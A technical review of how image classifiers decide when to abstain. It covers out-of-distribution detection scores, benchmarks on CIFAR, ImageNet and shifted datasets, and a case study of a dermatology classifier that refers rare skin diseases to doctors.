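On ImageNet, with no foreign training data, the plug-in rule with the residual score had the lowest area on five of eight foreign sets. On face photographs its area was 0.145, compared with 0.178 for SIRC and 0.241 for the softmax score. On the other three sets it did worse than the softmax score. With the L1 score, the plug-in rule did worse than the softmax score on all eight sets, and its area on the faces rose to 0.337. SIRC, also using the L1 score, was never more than 0.007 worse than the softmax score. The plug-in rule is optimal only with a good estimate of the density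 ratio. SIRC looks like the safer choice if users have no evidence that the second score works on the foreign images they expect.

### Two scores with two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, keep the two scores separate and give each its own threshold. Their system answers only if the OOD score indicates that the image is familiar and the confidence score indicates that the answer is likely to be right. A user can choose any two scores without putting them on a common scale or treating one as a density ratio.

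Separate thresholds don't combine two moderate doubts about the same image. In the worked example, a low top probability alone would lead to abstention only below 0.6, and a high density ratio alone only above about 0.67. A system that used those limits as separate thresholds would answer on an image with a top probability of 0.65 and a ratio of 0.6. The density-ratio rule would abstain, because it gives that image a score of 0.355, far above the limit of 0.2.

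Li, Sha and colleagues propose two measures for such systems. One is DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring". It is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of answers that are correct, and recall, the share of all known images that get a correct answer. Suppose a test has 100 known and 100 foreign images, and the system answers 90 of them, classifying 70 known images correctly and 5 wrongly, and assigning a known class to 15 foreign ones. Precision is 70/90 and recall is 70/100, so F1 is 0.74.

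DS-AURC adapts the area under the risk-coverage curve. It measures coverage only on images from classes the classifier learned, and counts any answer on an image from another class as an error. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B, a transformer network, on ImageNet. The first figure in each cell is DS-F1 in percent and the second is DS-AURC. The middle row gives the best result for each measure across all second scores. The near and far test sets contain different numbers of foreign images, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

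| | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability alone | 67.4 / 0.202 | 57.0 / 0.368 | 70.6 / 0.241 | 79.1 / 0.098 |
| With the best second score | 67.7 / 0.196 | 59.2 / 0.313 | 70.7 / 0.226 | 79.6 / 0.077 |
| Reduction in DS-AURC | 3% | 15% | 6% | 21% |

A second score helps considerably with far-OOD images but little with near-OOD ones, especially when measured by DS-F1. The best second score varies by column. A detector based on correlations between features gave the best far-OOD results on CIFAR-100, while Mahalanobis distance gave the lowest DS-AURC in both ImageNet columns.

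These figures are optimistic because both measures choose the thresholds on the test images. A low enough threshold on the second score accepts every image, which is the same as not using that score. Two scores can therefore never do worse than one on these measures, and a small gain may be luck.

Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing the thresholds on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the foreign set and then applying them to CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits. Using both thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for the confidence threshold alone and 24.9 for the OOD threshold alone. If the thresholds had been chosen on the digits, F1 would have been 31.9 with both, 27.2 with the confidence threshold alone and 30.3 with the OOD threshold alone. The second threshold still helped, but choosing the thresholds on a different foreign set lowered F1 by more than the second threshold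 raised it.

Li, Sha and colleagues also retested the earlier methods on their own benchmark, with one threshold each. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, the AURC was 0.203 for the top softmax probability, about 0.199 for SIRC and 0.199 for the plug-in rule with the residual score. On ImageNet, SIRC and the plug-in rule both did slightly worse than the top softmax probability. These results are much less favourable to the plug-in rule than its original tests. One possible reason is that they tuned each method to detect foreign images, not to reduce the combined risk.

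On near-OOD images, better training helped more than adding a second score. The SURE+ training recipe combines strong image alterations, an optimizer that favours stable solutions and a running average of the network's weights. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the near-OOD DS-AURC of the plain softmax score by 14%, from 0.202 to 0.173. Part of this improvement must come from fewer errors on known images, since accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

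### What pretraining changed

A network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so pretraining on thousands of other classes can help it detect that a dog is unfamiliar. In 2021, Fort and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. They then tested how well it detected CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 96%, up from the previous best of about 85%, and the top softmax probability alone reached 92%. The researchers also tried the task themselves and scored an estimated 96%.

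Pretraining did not help every network equally. A smaller pretrained ResNet reached an AUROC of only 82%. A larger one had about the same CIFAR-100 accuracy as the transformer but an AUROC of 90%. Labels in the pretraining data also mattered. A transformer pretrained without labels reached 89%. One pretrained with labels reached 93%, after the researchers stopped its training early to match the first transformer's accuracy.

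The CIFAR-10 classes were "unseen" only in the sense that they were missing from the fine-tuned classifier's label list. The network had already been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which includes everyday things such as dogs and airplanes. That makes the result a fair test for a garden camera, where most visitors are animals that people have photographed many times, but it provides less evidence about objects that are also missing from the pretraining data.

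Newer foundation models, which learn from very large general collections, continue the trend. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several without tuning, using ImageNet as the known set and species, scenes and textures as the foreign sets. DINOv2, trained on images without labels, beat the others, including CLIP, by a large margin. DINOv2's OOD score was an image's distance to its nearest neighbours among the known images.

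Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet then made detection worse on three of the four foreign sets, whereas in Fort and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, fine-tuning had made foreign images easier to separate. The two findings may be compatible, because fine-tuning pulls the known classes into tight clusters, which helps if foreign images stay outside them, but it can also discard features that the known classes don't need. Anyone who fine-tunes a foundation model should probably measure detection before and after.

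Li, Sha and colleagues more recently compared DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with DeiT-B, a smaller network trained on ImageNet alone. The DS-AURC of the top softmax probability was 0.168 on near-OOD images and 0.048 on far-OOD images with DINOv3, compared with 0.241 and 0.098 with DeiT-B. Adding a good second score lowered DINOv3's near-OOD figure to 0.146, a 13% reduction, which is about twice what the best second score achieved with DeiT-B. The weak near-OOD results may therefore be due as much to the features as to the scores.

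Li, Lu and colleagues argue that larger models and more data don't remove the basic mismatch, because the scores still measure how unusual the features are or how uncertain the label is, rather than whether the image belongs to a class the classifier never learned. The improvements are consistent with this argument, but they show that the mismatch causes fewer errors when the features already distinguish many classes beyond those on the label list.

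A pretrained network can also learn to detect a foreign class from a few labelled examples once that class has appeared. Fort and colleagues added the foreign classes as extra outputs to a simple final layer and used the total probability of the known classes as the confidence score. With one labelled image per foreign class, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 98.7%, and with ten it rose to 99.5%. If the garden camera keeps abstaining on goats, labelling a few of those pictures is likely to be more useful than adding another detection score. The labelled pictures can help the system abstain on goats even if it never learns to name them.

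### Class lists that users can edit

CLIP and similar vision-language models classify an image by comparing its embedding, a list of numbers that the model computes, with the embeddings of phrases. Users can therefore add a class by adding its name to a list, without any example images.

Fort and colleagues used CLIP to detect images from classes outside a given list. When they gave it only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, the top probability separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the CIFAR-10 names to the list and using the total probability of the CIFAR-100 names as the score raised the AUROC to 94.7% without any training. For images of house numbers, adding just the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

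In the garden example, suppose a vision-language model gives the goat picture the same scores as before, 1, −2, −2, −3 and −3, and the user adds "goat", which scores 6. The softmax now puts 99% on "goat" and less than 1% on the five garden animals combined. This works because the picture no longer has to fit one of those five. But the user has to anticipate goats, and in the experiments the added names matched the foreign images exactly.

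If these models have learned a class well but it is missing from the list, adding its name may be enough. The list can also include classes the model has learned little about. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for research on foreign inputs, tested CLIP on a specialized task involving almonds. CLIP classified only 20.3% of the images from known classes correctly, and three detection methods built on it generally did worse than specialized methods. In such cases, an image of a listed class can be as unfamiliar to the model as a foreign image, and editing the list won't help.

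Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, developed a confidence score for vision-language models that also needs no training. The obvious score is the similarity between the image and the name of the predicted class. They found that this similarity varies a lot between images of the same class, and that some classes vary much more than others, so one threshold can't suit them all. Their method, MA-PaPSP, adds a memory of captioned images:

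1. Compute the embedding of the new image and find the most similar items in the memory.
2. Average the caption embeddings of those items, giving closer matches more weight.
3. Compare this average with the name of every class on the list.
4. Apply a softmax to these similarities, and use the probability of the predicted class as the confidence score.

Averaging reduces the variation between images, and the softmax puts the scores of different classes on a common scale. With a memory of about 15 million general web images, the method lowered AURC from 0.074 to 0.063 on flower species, from 0.169 to 0.114 on pet breeds and from 0.113 to 0.088 on human actions. The exact gains are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. One table gives a starting AURC of 0.172 for flowers in what appears to be the same set-up, and swaps the final figures for pets and actions.

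The choice of memory matters as much as the method. AURC fell to 0.076 on pets and 0.078 on actions when the memory held training images from the task itself, but rose to 0.228 and 0.232 when it held images of flowers, which was much worse than using no memory. Sarkar and colleagues report that about 15 samples can be enough for a classification task if they come from the right domain. A user who adds a class to the list might therefore also add a few captioned pictures of it to the memory.

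However, this method doesn't solve the problem of the unlisted goat, because the softmax in its last step covers only the listed classes. The score again measures how well "cat" fits compared with the other listed animals. The classification tests contained only images of listed classes, so they don't show how the method handles foreign ones. When the model writes captions instead of choosing from a list, Sarkar and colleagues generate the alternatives automatically by replacing nouns in the caption, so "a cat on a lawn" might compete with "a goat on a lawn". Adding generated names to a classifier's list might similarly catch some foreign objects the user didn't foresee, but they didn't test this.

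## Rare and unseen skin diseases in a dermatology classifier

A clinic's photographs usually include many cases of acne and eczema but only a few of most other skin diseases. Together, these rare diseases can make up a fifth of all cases. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to name the common diseases and to detect the others, so that a doctor can take over those cases.

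The paper calls the rare diseases "outliers", but those in its test set are unseen classes, like the goat, rather than outliers like the hairless cat. They are also near-OOD, because a rash the classifier never learned still resembles the rashes it was trained on.

### 26 diseases to name and 199 to refer

The data consist of 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras, and several dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. Roy and colleagues left out patients with more than one condition. Of the remaining conditions, 26 had at least 100 cases each and became classes. The other 199 had fewer, sometimes only one. The table shows the number of conditions in each part of the data, with the number of cases in brackets.

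| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 26 (8,854) | 26 (1,251) | 26 (1,192) |
| Rare conditions | 68 (1,111) | 66 (1,082) | 65 (937) |

No rare condition appears in more than one column, so the classifier has to detect 65 diseases in the test set that were not in its training data. This is harder than real use, where some of the 68 rare training conditions would appear again. Rare conditions also make up 44% of test cases, compared with 22% of cases in the full dataset.

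"Rare" here means rare in this collection. The unseen test conditions include chickenpox, shingles and rosacea, which most doctors know well, so doctors can settle many of the referred cases quickly.

### The hierarchical outlier loss

Roy and colleagues give each of the 68 rare training conditions its own output in the classifier, for a total of 94 outputs. A simpler design would add a single "reject bucket" output for everything that isn't a common condition, but that output would have to cover insect bites, tattoos and skin metastases, which have little in common.

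1. The network computes features for each photograph, averages them over the case and turns them into 94 probabilities.
2. The fine loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct condition.
3. The network adds up the probabilities of the 26 common conditions, and separately those of the 68 rare ones. The coarse loss is the negative logarithm of the correct group's total.
4. Training minimizes the fine loss plus $\lambda$ times the coarse loss:

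$$L = -\log p(\text{condition}\mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log p(\text{group}\mid x).$$

5. For a new patient, the total probability of the 68 rare conditions is the OOD score. If it is above a threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise it names the most probable common condition.

Suppose a training case shows chilblains, one of the rare conditions, and the network gives chilblains a probability of 0.2. The fine loss is 1.61 regardless of how the network divides the other 0.8 among the remaining conditions. If 0.5 of it goes to other rare conditions, the coarse loss is 0.36, but if all of it goes to common conditions, the coarse loss is 1.61. The coarse loss therefore penalizes confusing chilblains with a common condition such as eczema more than confusing it with another rare one.

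Adding up the probabilities of the 68 rare training conditions helps with diseases that were not in the training data. A case of shingles may not look much like any of the 68, so none of them gets a probability above, say, 0.05. But if their probabilities add up to 0.6, the system still refers the patient.

### How well the detector works

Roy and colleagues compared the loss with older methods, always starting from a network pretrained on a very large collection of everyday photographs. The table reports AUROC and accuracy as percentages. AUROC measures how well the score separates unseen conditions from common ones, and accuracy covers only the common ones. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when an image belongs to none of them.

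| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| One reject bucket | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| 68 rare outputs, $\lambda=0$ | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| 68 rare outputs, $\lambda=0.1$ | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| 68 rare outputs, $\lambda=1$ | 71.3 | 50.5 |

Most of the gain over the reject bucket comes from the separate outputs. At $\lambda=0.1$, the coarse loss adds about one point of AUROC, no more than the typical variation between training runs, and slightly lowers accuracy. At $\lambda=1$, it seriously hurts performance, probably because training then favors separating common conditions from rare ones over telling the common conditions apart.

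Mahalanobis distance, which did well on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained transformer, came last among the older methods. Roy and colleagues suspect that some of the common conditions have too few cases to reliably estimate how 512 features vary together.

AUROC also rose with the number of rare conditions used in training, from 73.1 with 17 conditions to 77.4 with 34, 78.7 with 51 and 79.4 with all 68. Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect more conditions to help further, although the last increase is smaller than the variation between runs.

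Their final system is an ensemble of five networks, selected from 40 that they trained using four kinds of pretraining, two losses and five runs of each combination. They built the ensemble by repeatedly adding the network that most improved detection on the validation set. Three of the selected networks were pretrained on everyday photographs and two on unlabelled skin photographs, and all five used the hierarchical loss. AUROC rose to 83.0 and accuracy to 76.3. Five networks with the same everyday-photograph pretraining had already reached an AUROC of 81.6, so mixing pretraining methods contributed only a small part of the improvement.

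An AUROC of 83 still leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups. A threshold that correctly classifies 95% of one group misclassifies 61.4% of the other, though Roy and colleagues don't specify which group they hold at 95%. The AUROC was higher, at 89.2, for unseen conditions that dermatologists had rated as high-risk if left untreated, but there were only 64 such cases.

### Skin tone or unfamiliar disease?

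Roy and colleagues also tested detection separately by skin type. The ensemble's AUROC was between 82.9 and 84.8 for patients with white to brown skin and 94.3 for those with dark brown or black skin. The 94.3 is based on 28 common cases and 18 unseen ones, so it is weak evidence that the detector works equally well on dark skin.

The effect of skin tone on a classifier can also be hard to separate from the effect of unfamiliar disease. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) notes that the usual public archives mostly contain images of lighter skin and of cancers and other growths. A model that fails on a dark-skinned patient with eczema may fail because of the skin tone, because it never learned eczema, or both. The study separates the two effects using one dataset with matching diagnoses across skin tones and another with varied skin tones and diseases that aren't growths.

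Features from cancer-specialized models failed to group the unfamiliar diseases together even before anyone trained a classifier on those features. Features from models pretrained on dermatology more broadly kept much more useful structure. This affects what to do after abstaining. More photographs of growths on dark skin won't help if eczema is missing from the classifier's list of diseases, because none of its possible answers is correct. If eczema is on the list but the training photographs show it only on light skin, the obvious next step is to collect photographs of eczema on darker skin.

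### Why detectors reject rare known classes

In Roy and colleagues' test, abstaining on a rare disease is always correct, because no rare disease is on the list. The task is harder when the list includes rare classes. The garden classifier, for example, should name a badger, which is rare but on its list, and abstain on a goat, which is not on the list.

In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained six detection methods on ordinary CIFAR-10 and on a long-tailed version, in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. The AUROC of the top softmax probability fell from 85.9% to 72.3%, and that of outlier exposure fell from 96.7% to 89.9%. The long-tailed version also has fewer images overall, which may explain part of the drop.

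A possible reason appeared in a plot of the network's features, where images of rare known classes, such as horses and ships, overlapped heavily with the foreign images, while common classes, such as airplanes and birds, stayed apart from them. Adding standard methods for rare classes, including logit adjustment, to outlier exposure did not raise its AUROC on this dataset.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) report detection results separately for common and rare classes. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for separating each group from out-of-distribution images on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. COCL is their method.

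| Method | CIFAR-10, common | CIFAR-10, rare | CIFAR-100, common | CIFAR-100, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.0 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 64.1 |
| One reject bucket | 95.8 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 66.1 |
| COCL | 96.3 | 91.9 | 87.7 | 74.9 |

A single overall AUROC would hide most of this difference. Miao and colleagues also found that networks made the opposite mistake, confidently assigning foreign images to common classes. In a clinic, a system that made both mistakes would needlessly refer patients with rare diseases it could have named, and would label some diseases it never learned as eczema.

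### Remedies for long-tailed training

Wang and colleagues' method, PASCL, changes the features during training by pulling images of the same rare class together and pushing them away from foreign images and other rare classes. It leaves common classes out of this step because they are already well separated, and it doesn't pull foreign images together because they don't share a class. A second set of final and normalization layers, trained only on known images, then predicts the class.

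On ImageNet-LT, PASCL raised accuracy on rare classes from 20.9% with outlier exposure to 36.3%, but raised AUROC only from 66.3% to 68.0%. The second set of layers accounts for much of the overall accuracy gain and has no effect on detection. The evidence that PASCL helps a model classify rare classes correctly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it keeps the model from rejecting them.

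*EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) uses several outputs for foreign images, much like Roy and colleagues, but doesn't need labels for those images. During training, it assigns each foreign image to whichever of these outputs currently gives it the highest score. It also pastes crops of rare-class images onto foreign backgrounds, so that the network has to recognize the object itself. Its AUROC on ImageNet-LT was 69.8%. It was more accurate than PASCL on common classes (59.5% against 54.7%) but slightly less accurate on rare ones (34.1% against 36.3%).

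Wei and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate classifier would be enough to detect unseen classes. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, a strong method for rare classes had an accuracy of 54.5% and a detection AUROC of 65.0%. Adding EAT lowered accuracy to 52.3% but raised AUROC to 73.1%, so accuracy was a poor guide to detection.

COCL combines one reject bucket with changes to the features and a correction to the logits after training. The correction subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of each class's share of the training images. With a multiple of 1, it adds 1.6 to the logit of a class with 20% of the images and 6.9 to that of a class with 0.1%. COCL gives the reject bucket a nominal share of 100%, so its logit stays the same. The rarer a class is, the more its logit rises relative to the reject bucket's. On ImageNet-LT, this correction alone raised rare-class accuracy from 8.0% to 26.0%,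 and the full method reached an AUROC of 71.9%.

In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) choose the foreign training images more carefully, sorting them into those that resemble common classes, rare classes or neither. They also adjust the strength of the pulling and pushing to the size of each class. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) start from a pretrained model, link images in a graph and use those links to refine the images' features. Both groups report better detection than earlier methods.

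It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to skin diseases, which resemble one another. With long-tailed CIFAR-100 as the known set and the similar classes of CIFAR-10 as the foreign set, COCL had an AUROC of 62.1%, no better than outlier exposure at 62.6%. The methods also train on large foreign collections. The one used for ImageNet-LT had more than half a million images, whereas Roy and colleagues had 1,111 rare training cases.

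### What a mistake costs

Roy and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to any wrong diagnosis, whether the patient has a common condition or an unseen one. Abstaining on a common condition has a penalty of 0.5, because the patient can still get advice elsewhere. Abstentions on unseen conditions and correct diagnoses have no penalty. A dermatologist checked these values, which Roy and colleagues describe as rough approximations.

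The final ensemble had a lower total cost than a baseline ensemble with a reject bucket and standard ImageNet pretraining, whatever share of unseen conditions the threshold was set to catch. The final ensemble's cost was lowest when it caught 92% of them.

That setting depends heavily on the make-up of the test set. Naming a common condition for every test patient would give an average penalty of 0.57 per patient, compared with 0.28 for referring everyone. If the share of rare conditions were 22%, as in the full data, the penalties would be about 0.40 and 0.39. A clinic with fewer rare diseases than the test set would probably do better with a less cautious threshold.

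The confidence score also leaves out part of the expected loss. Suppose the classifier gives each of two patients a total probability of 0.1 for rare conditions. It gives the first patient 0.85 for psoriasis, and the second 0.45 each for psoriasis and eczema. If these probabilities are right, naming psoriasis has an expected loss of 0.15 for the first patient and 0.55 for the second, while referral has a loss of 0.45 for either. The system should refer only the second patient, but Roy and colleagues' score is 0.9 for both. A better rule would combine doubt about the diagnosis with doubt about whether the disease is on the list, as the density-ratio rule does.

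### When should a disease become a class?

Roy and colleagues took their minimum of 100 cases per class from earlier work on the same data and kept it fixed in every experiment. Their cost values can't be used to choose a better minimum, because the cost of a referral depends on which diseases are on the list. Referring a patient with a listed disease costs 0.5, but the same referral costs 0 if the disease is taken off the list. With an empty list, the system would refer everyone at a total cost of 0.

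To compare lists fairly, the penalties for errors have to depend on what happens to the patient. Scabies is one of the 199 rare conditions in this collection. In the invented example below, a family doctor could treat scabies once the system has named it, so a referral is needless and has a penalty of 1. A missed rare diagnosis, such as calling scabies eczema, has a penalty of 5 because the patient gets the wrong treatment. A wrong reassurance, giving a dangerous disease a harmless name, has a penalty of 50.

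| Result for 100 scabies patients | Cost each | Scabies not a class | Scabies a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Needless referral | 1 | 80 | 15 |
| Missed rare diagnosis | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong reassurance | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost | | 180 | 140 |

Making scabies a class reduces the total loss by 40, even though the system misses more cases than before. But the new class also affects other patients. If the system wrongly labels eight eczema patients "scabies", at a loss of 5 each, that cancels the reduction. Giving a single patient with a dangerous rash that label instead of a referral would more than cancel it.

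The last column depends on the number of training examples. With fewer photographs, the system might diagnose 30 of the 100 patients correctly, refer 30 and miss 40. The total penalty would be 230, so scabies should stay off the list. Better pretraining might reduce the number of photographs needed.

The clinic also needs enough test cases to show that a class is safe to use, and a disease with enough cases to train the class can still have too few for this. Under Roy and colleagues' split, a condition with 100 cases has only about ten in the test set. If the classifier gets seven of them right, its true accuracy on that disease could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. With 70 right out of 100 test cases, the range would be 60% to 79%.

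A network trained with the hierarchical loss already has an output for each rare training condition, so a clinic can record which disease the system would have named while still referring those patients. Once the confirmed diagnoses show that naming a disease would be better than referring it, the clinic can add it to the list of diseases the system names. Adding a disease that needs a specialist anyway has little benefit, however many photographs the clinic collects.

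## Known classes under new conditions

Tissue slides look different from one hospital to the next, partly because laboratories use different stains and scanners. A tumour classifier may therefore flag every slide from a new hospital as unfamiliar, although the right answer is still "tumour" or "no tumour". Abstaining on all of them would discard many correct answers.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) includes this problem in a collection of ten datasets with real changes in conditions. The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, has 455,954 small images of tissue from five hospitals, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Standard training gave substantially worse results under the new conditions on all ten datasets, but Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which this happens. They left out others, including one of driving scenes from different places,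 because the change barely affected performance.

Rabanser and Papernot used Camelyon17 to test how new conditions affect abstention. In their tests, the accuracy-coverage curve fell farther below its perfect-ordering bound as the shift grew. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy images because the classifier is confident about many of its mistakes.

However, the gap also grows with the number of errors, so some of the widening would occur even if the score ranked images equally well.

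### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) want one score to catch errors on ordinary images, on unseen classes and on known classes under new conditions. They argue that detecting unfamiliar images is the wrong goal, because it misses errors on familiar images and can reject images that the classifier labels correctly.

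A novelty detector can make the system abstain on every picture from the garden camera's first snow, even if the classifier would get most of them right. Suppose it is right on 92 of 100 snowy pictures, and the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for an abstention. Answering all 100 gives a total penalty of 8, and abstaining on all of them gives 10. Abstaining on only 12 doubtful pictures that include six of the errors gives 3.2. To choose those pictures, the system needs a score that ranks snowy pictures by how likely the classifier is to be wrong, rather than one that only detects snow.

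Liang and colleagues propose margin scores, which measure how far the top class is ahead of its rivals using raw logits instead of softmax probabilities. One of these, called the logit gap here, is the difference between the two largest logits, and it did well in Cattelan and Silva's repair of EfficientNet-V2-XL. Scaling all the logits by the same factor never changes how the logit gap ranks images, but it can change how softmax probabilities rank them. Networks differ a lot in the scale of their logits, so using the logit gap removes one source of bad rankings.

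Liang and colleagues designed their scores for unseen classes as well, but the logit gap, like the repaired softmax scores, can't distinguish the goat from the cat. It can detect an unseen class only if the classifier also gives its top two known classes similar logits for that image.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best score from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier's answer is correct and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability density of image $x$ among the images that the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ its density among those it gets wrong. The best rule is to answer when

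$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \ge \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the threshold. The lemma states that no other rule that rejects the same share of correct answers accepts fewer errors.

Writing out the two densities shows how this relates to Chow's rule. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the image among all test images, $q(x)$ the probability that the classifier's answer to it is right, and $a$ the overall accuracy. By Bayes' rule,

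$$p_c(x) = \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{a}, \qquad p_w(x) = \frac{p(x)\,(1-q(x))}{1-a}, \qquad \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}.$$

The density $p(x)$ cancels, so the ratio doesn't depend on how unusual the image is. For a given accuracy, it depends only on $q$, the probability of a correct answer, and ranks images in the same order as $q$. With an accuracy of 80%, an image with $q=0.9$ has a ratio of 2.25, whether it shows grass or snow.

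Under a pure covariate shift, the labelling rule stays the same, so $q(x)$ doesn't change for any particular image. The best order of the images therefore stays the same at a new hospital. But the network's estimate of $q(x)$ may no longer be accurate, because it learned to make that estimate from the old images.

### Old and new scores as estimates of the ratio

Heng and Soh show that the top softmax probability gives the best order if it equals the true chance that the answer is right. They show that the logit gap also gives the best order if, in addition, the softmax puts nearly all its probability on two classes. With only two classes, a gap of 3 always means a top probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95, so the two scores rank images identically.

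Heng and Soh's own scores estimate the ratio from features. Ordinary distance scores measure how far an image is from the training images, whereas Heng and Soh divide the training images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, and compare the image's distances to the two groups.

- Δ-MDS fits bell-shaped distributions to the features of each group, with a centre for every class. Its score is higher when the new image is closer, in Mahalanobis distance, to a centre of the correctly classified images than to one of the misclassified images.
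- Δ-KNN uses nearest neighbours instead. If $u$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest correctly classified image and $v$ the distance to the $k$-th nearest misclassified one, the score is $\log(v/u)$. In practice, they average the log-distances over the $k$ nearest neighbours and recommend a $k$ between 25 and 50.

An ordinary fox might have $u=2$ and $v=4$, and a snowy fox $u=20$ and $v=40$. A plain nearest-neighbour score would mark the snowy fox as unreliable, but Δ-KNN gives both images 0.69. An image with $u=6$ and $v=5$ gets −0.18, because the classifier tends to make mistakes on similar pictures.

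The comparison becomes less informative as images get stranger. An image far enough from the training set is nearly the same distance from every training image, so $v/u$ approaches 1 whatever the image shows. The proof that Δ-KNN gives the best order also requires many training images of both kinds near every new one, which is least likely under new conditions. A network that has memorized its training set may misclassify too few training images for either method to work.

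Heng and Soh also add a feature score to a logit score, weighted so that neither dominates. They give a condition under which the sum of two optimal scores is also optimal. But two scores that both rank the same images optimally would rank them identically, so adding them would not change the ranking. If the sum does better, at least one of the scores must have been imperfect.

### Results on shifted ImageNet sets

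Heng and Soh tested a version of CLIP, which classifies from class names alone, and EVA, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. The table gives the normalized AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The "with sketches" columns give results on a mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and drawings of the same 1,000 classes. For CLIP, the softmax results use a close variant of the softmax score called MCM.

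| Score | CLIP, photographs | CLIP, with sketches | EVA, photographs | EVA, with sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.542 | 0.524 | 0.256 | 0.319 |
| SIRC | 1.04 | 0.968 | 0.290 | 0.350 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.699 | 0.680 | 0.322 | 0.271 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.643 | 0.619 | 0.321 | 0.265 |
| Logit gap | 0.246 | 0.234 | 0.161 | 0.197 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.257 | 0.311 | 0.183 | 0.189 |
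| Δ-KNN | 0.230 | 0.272 | 0.187 | 0.197 |
| Δ-MDS and logit gap | 0.197 | 0.204 | 0.155 | 0.172 |
| Δ-KNN and logit gap | 0.187 | 0.196 | 0.159 | 0.182 |

Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN, which compare correctly classified with misclassified training images, have much lower figures than the ordinary distance scores in every column. The combinations do best, both here and on average across the other shifted sets, which include artistic renditions, photographs chosen to fool classifiers and synthetic corruptions.

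However, most of the improvement over the softmax score comes from the logit gap, which needs no training features. The improvement also appears on ordinary, unshifted photographs, where CLIP's softmax score was already poor, much like the faulty scores that Cattelan and Silva repaired. This poor softmax score may also explain why SIRC did worse than random ranking on CLIP. If the softmax is nearly flat, SIRC's first factor is almost the same for every image, so its second score determines the ranking.

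For EVA, adding Δ-MDS to the logit gap lowers the figure by 4% on photographs alone and 13% when sketches are mixed in. For CLIP, adding Δ-KNN lowers it by 24% and 16%, so the larger benefit one would hope for under new conditions isn't consistent. A score also does better on the mixed test sets if it ranks photographs above sketches, which are harder to classify. A hospital whose images all come from a new scanner can't benefit from this, because it has no images from familiar conditions to rank above the new ones.

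The best partner for the logit gap depends on how the network learned. Heng and Soh expected Δ-MDS to suit EVA, because training with a softmax tends to produce roughly bell-shaped clusters of features, and Δ-KNN to suit CLIP, whose training doesn't. The results agree, though the differences are small. The choice of classifier matters more. On the four test sets that cover all 1,000 classes, EVA's best average AURC was 0.039 and CLIP's was 0.064. (The text of the paper compares EVA with a figure of 0.050 for CLIP, which is an average over a different group of sets.)

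Δ-KNN needs few labelled images. On ordinary ImageNet, combining it with the logit gap gave an AURC of 0.040 with all the training images, 0.046 with 1% of them, and 0.048 with about one image per class. The logit gap alone also had an AURC of 0.048. Δ-MDS needs more labelled images, and the AURC of its combination with the logit gap rose to 0.105 with only 1% of them.

### When an old threshold stops working

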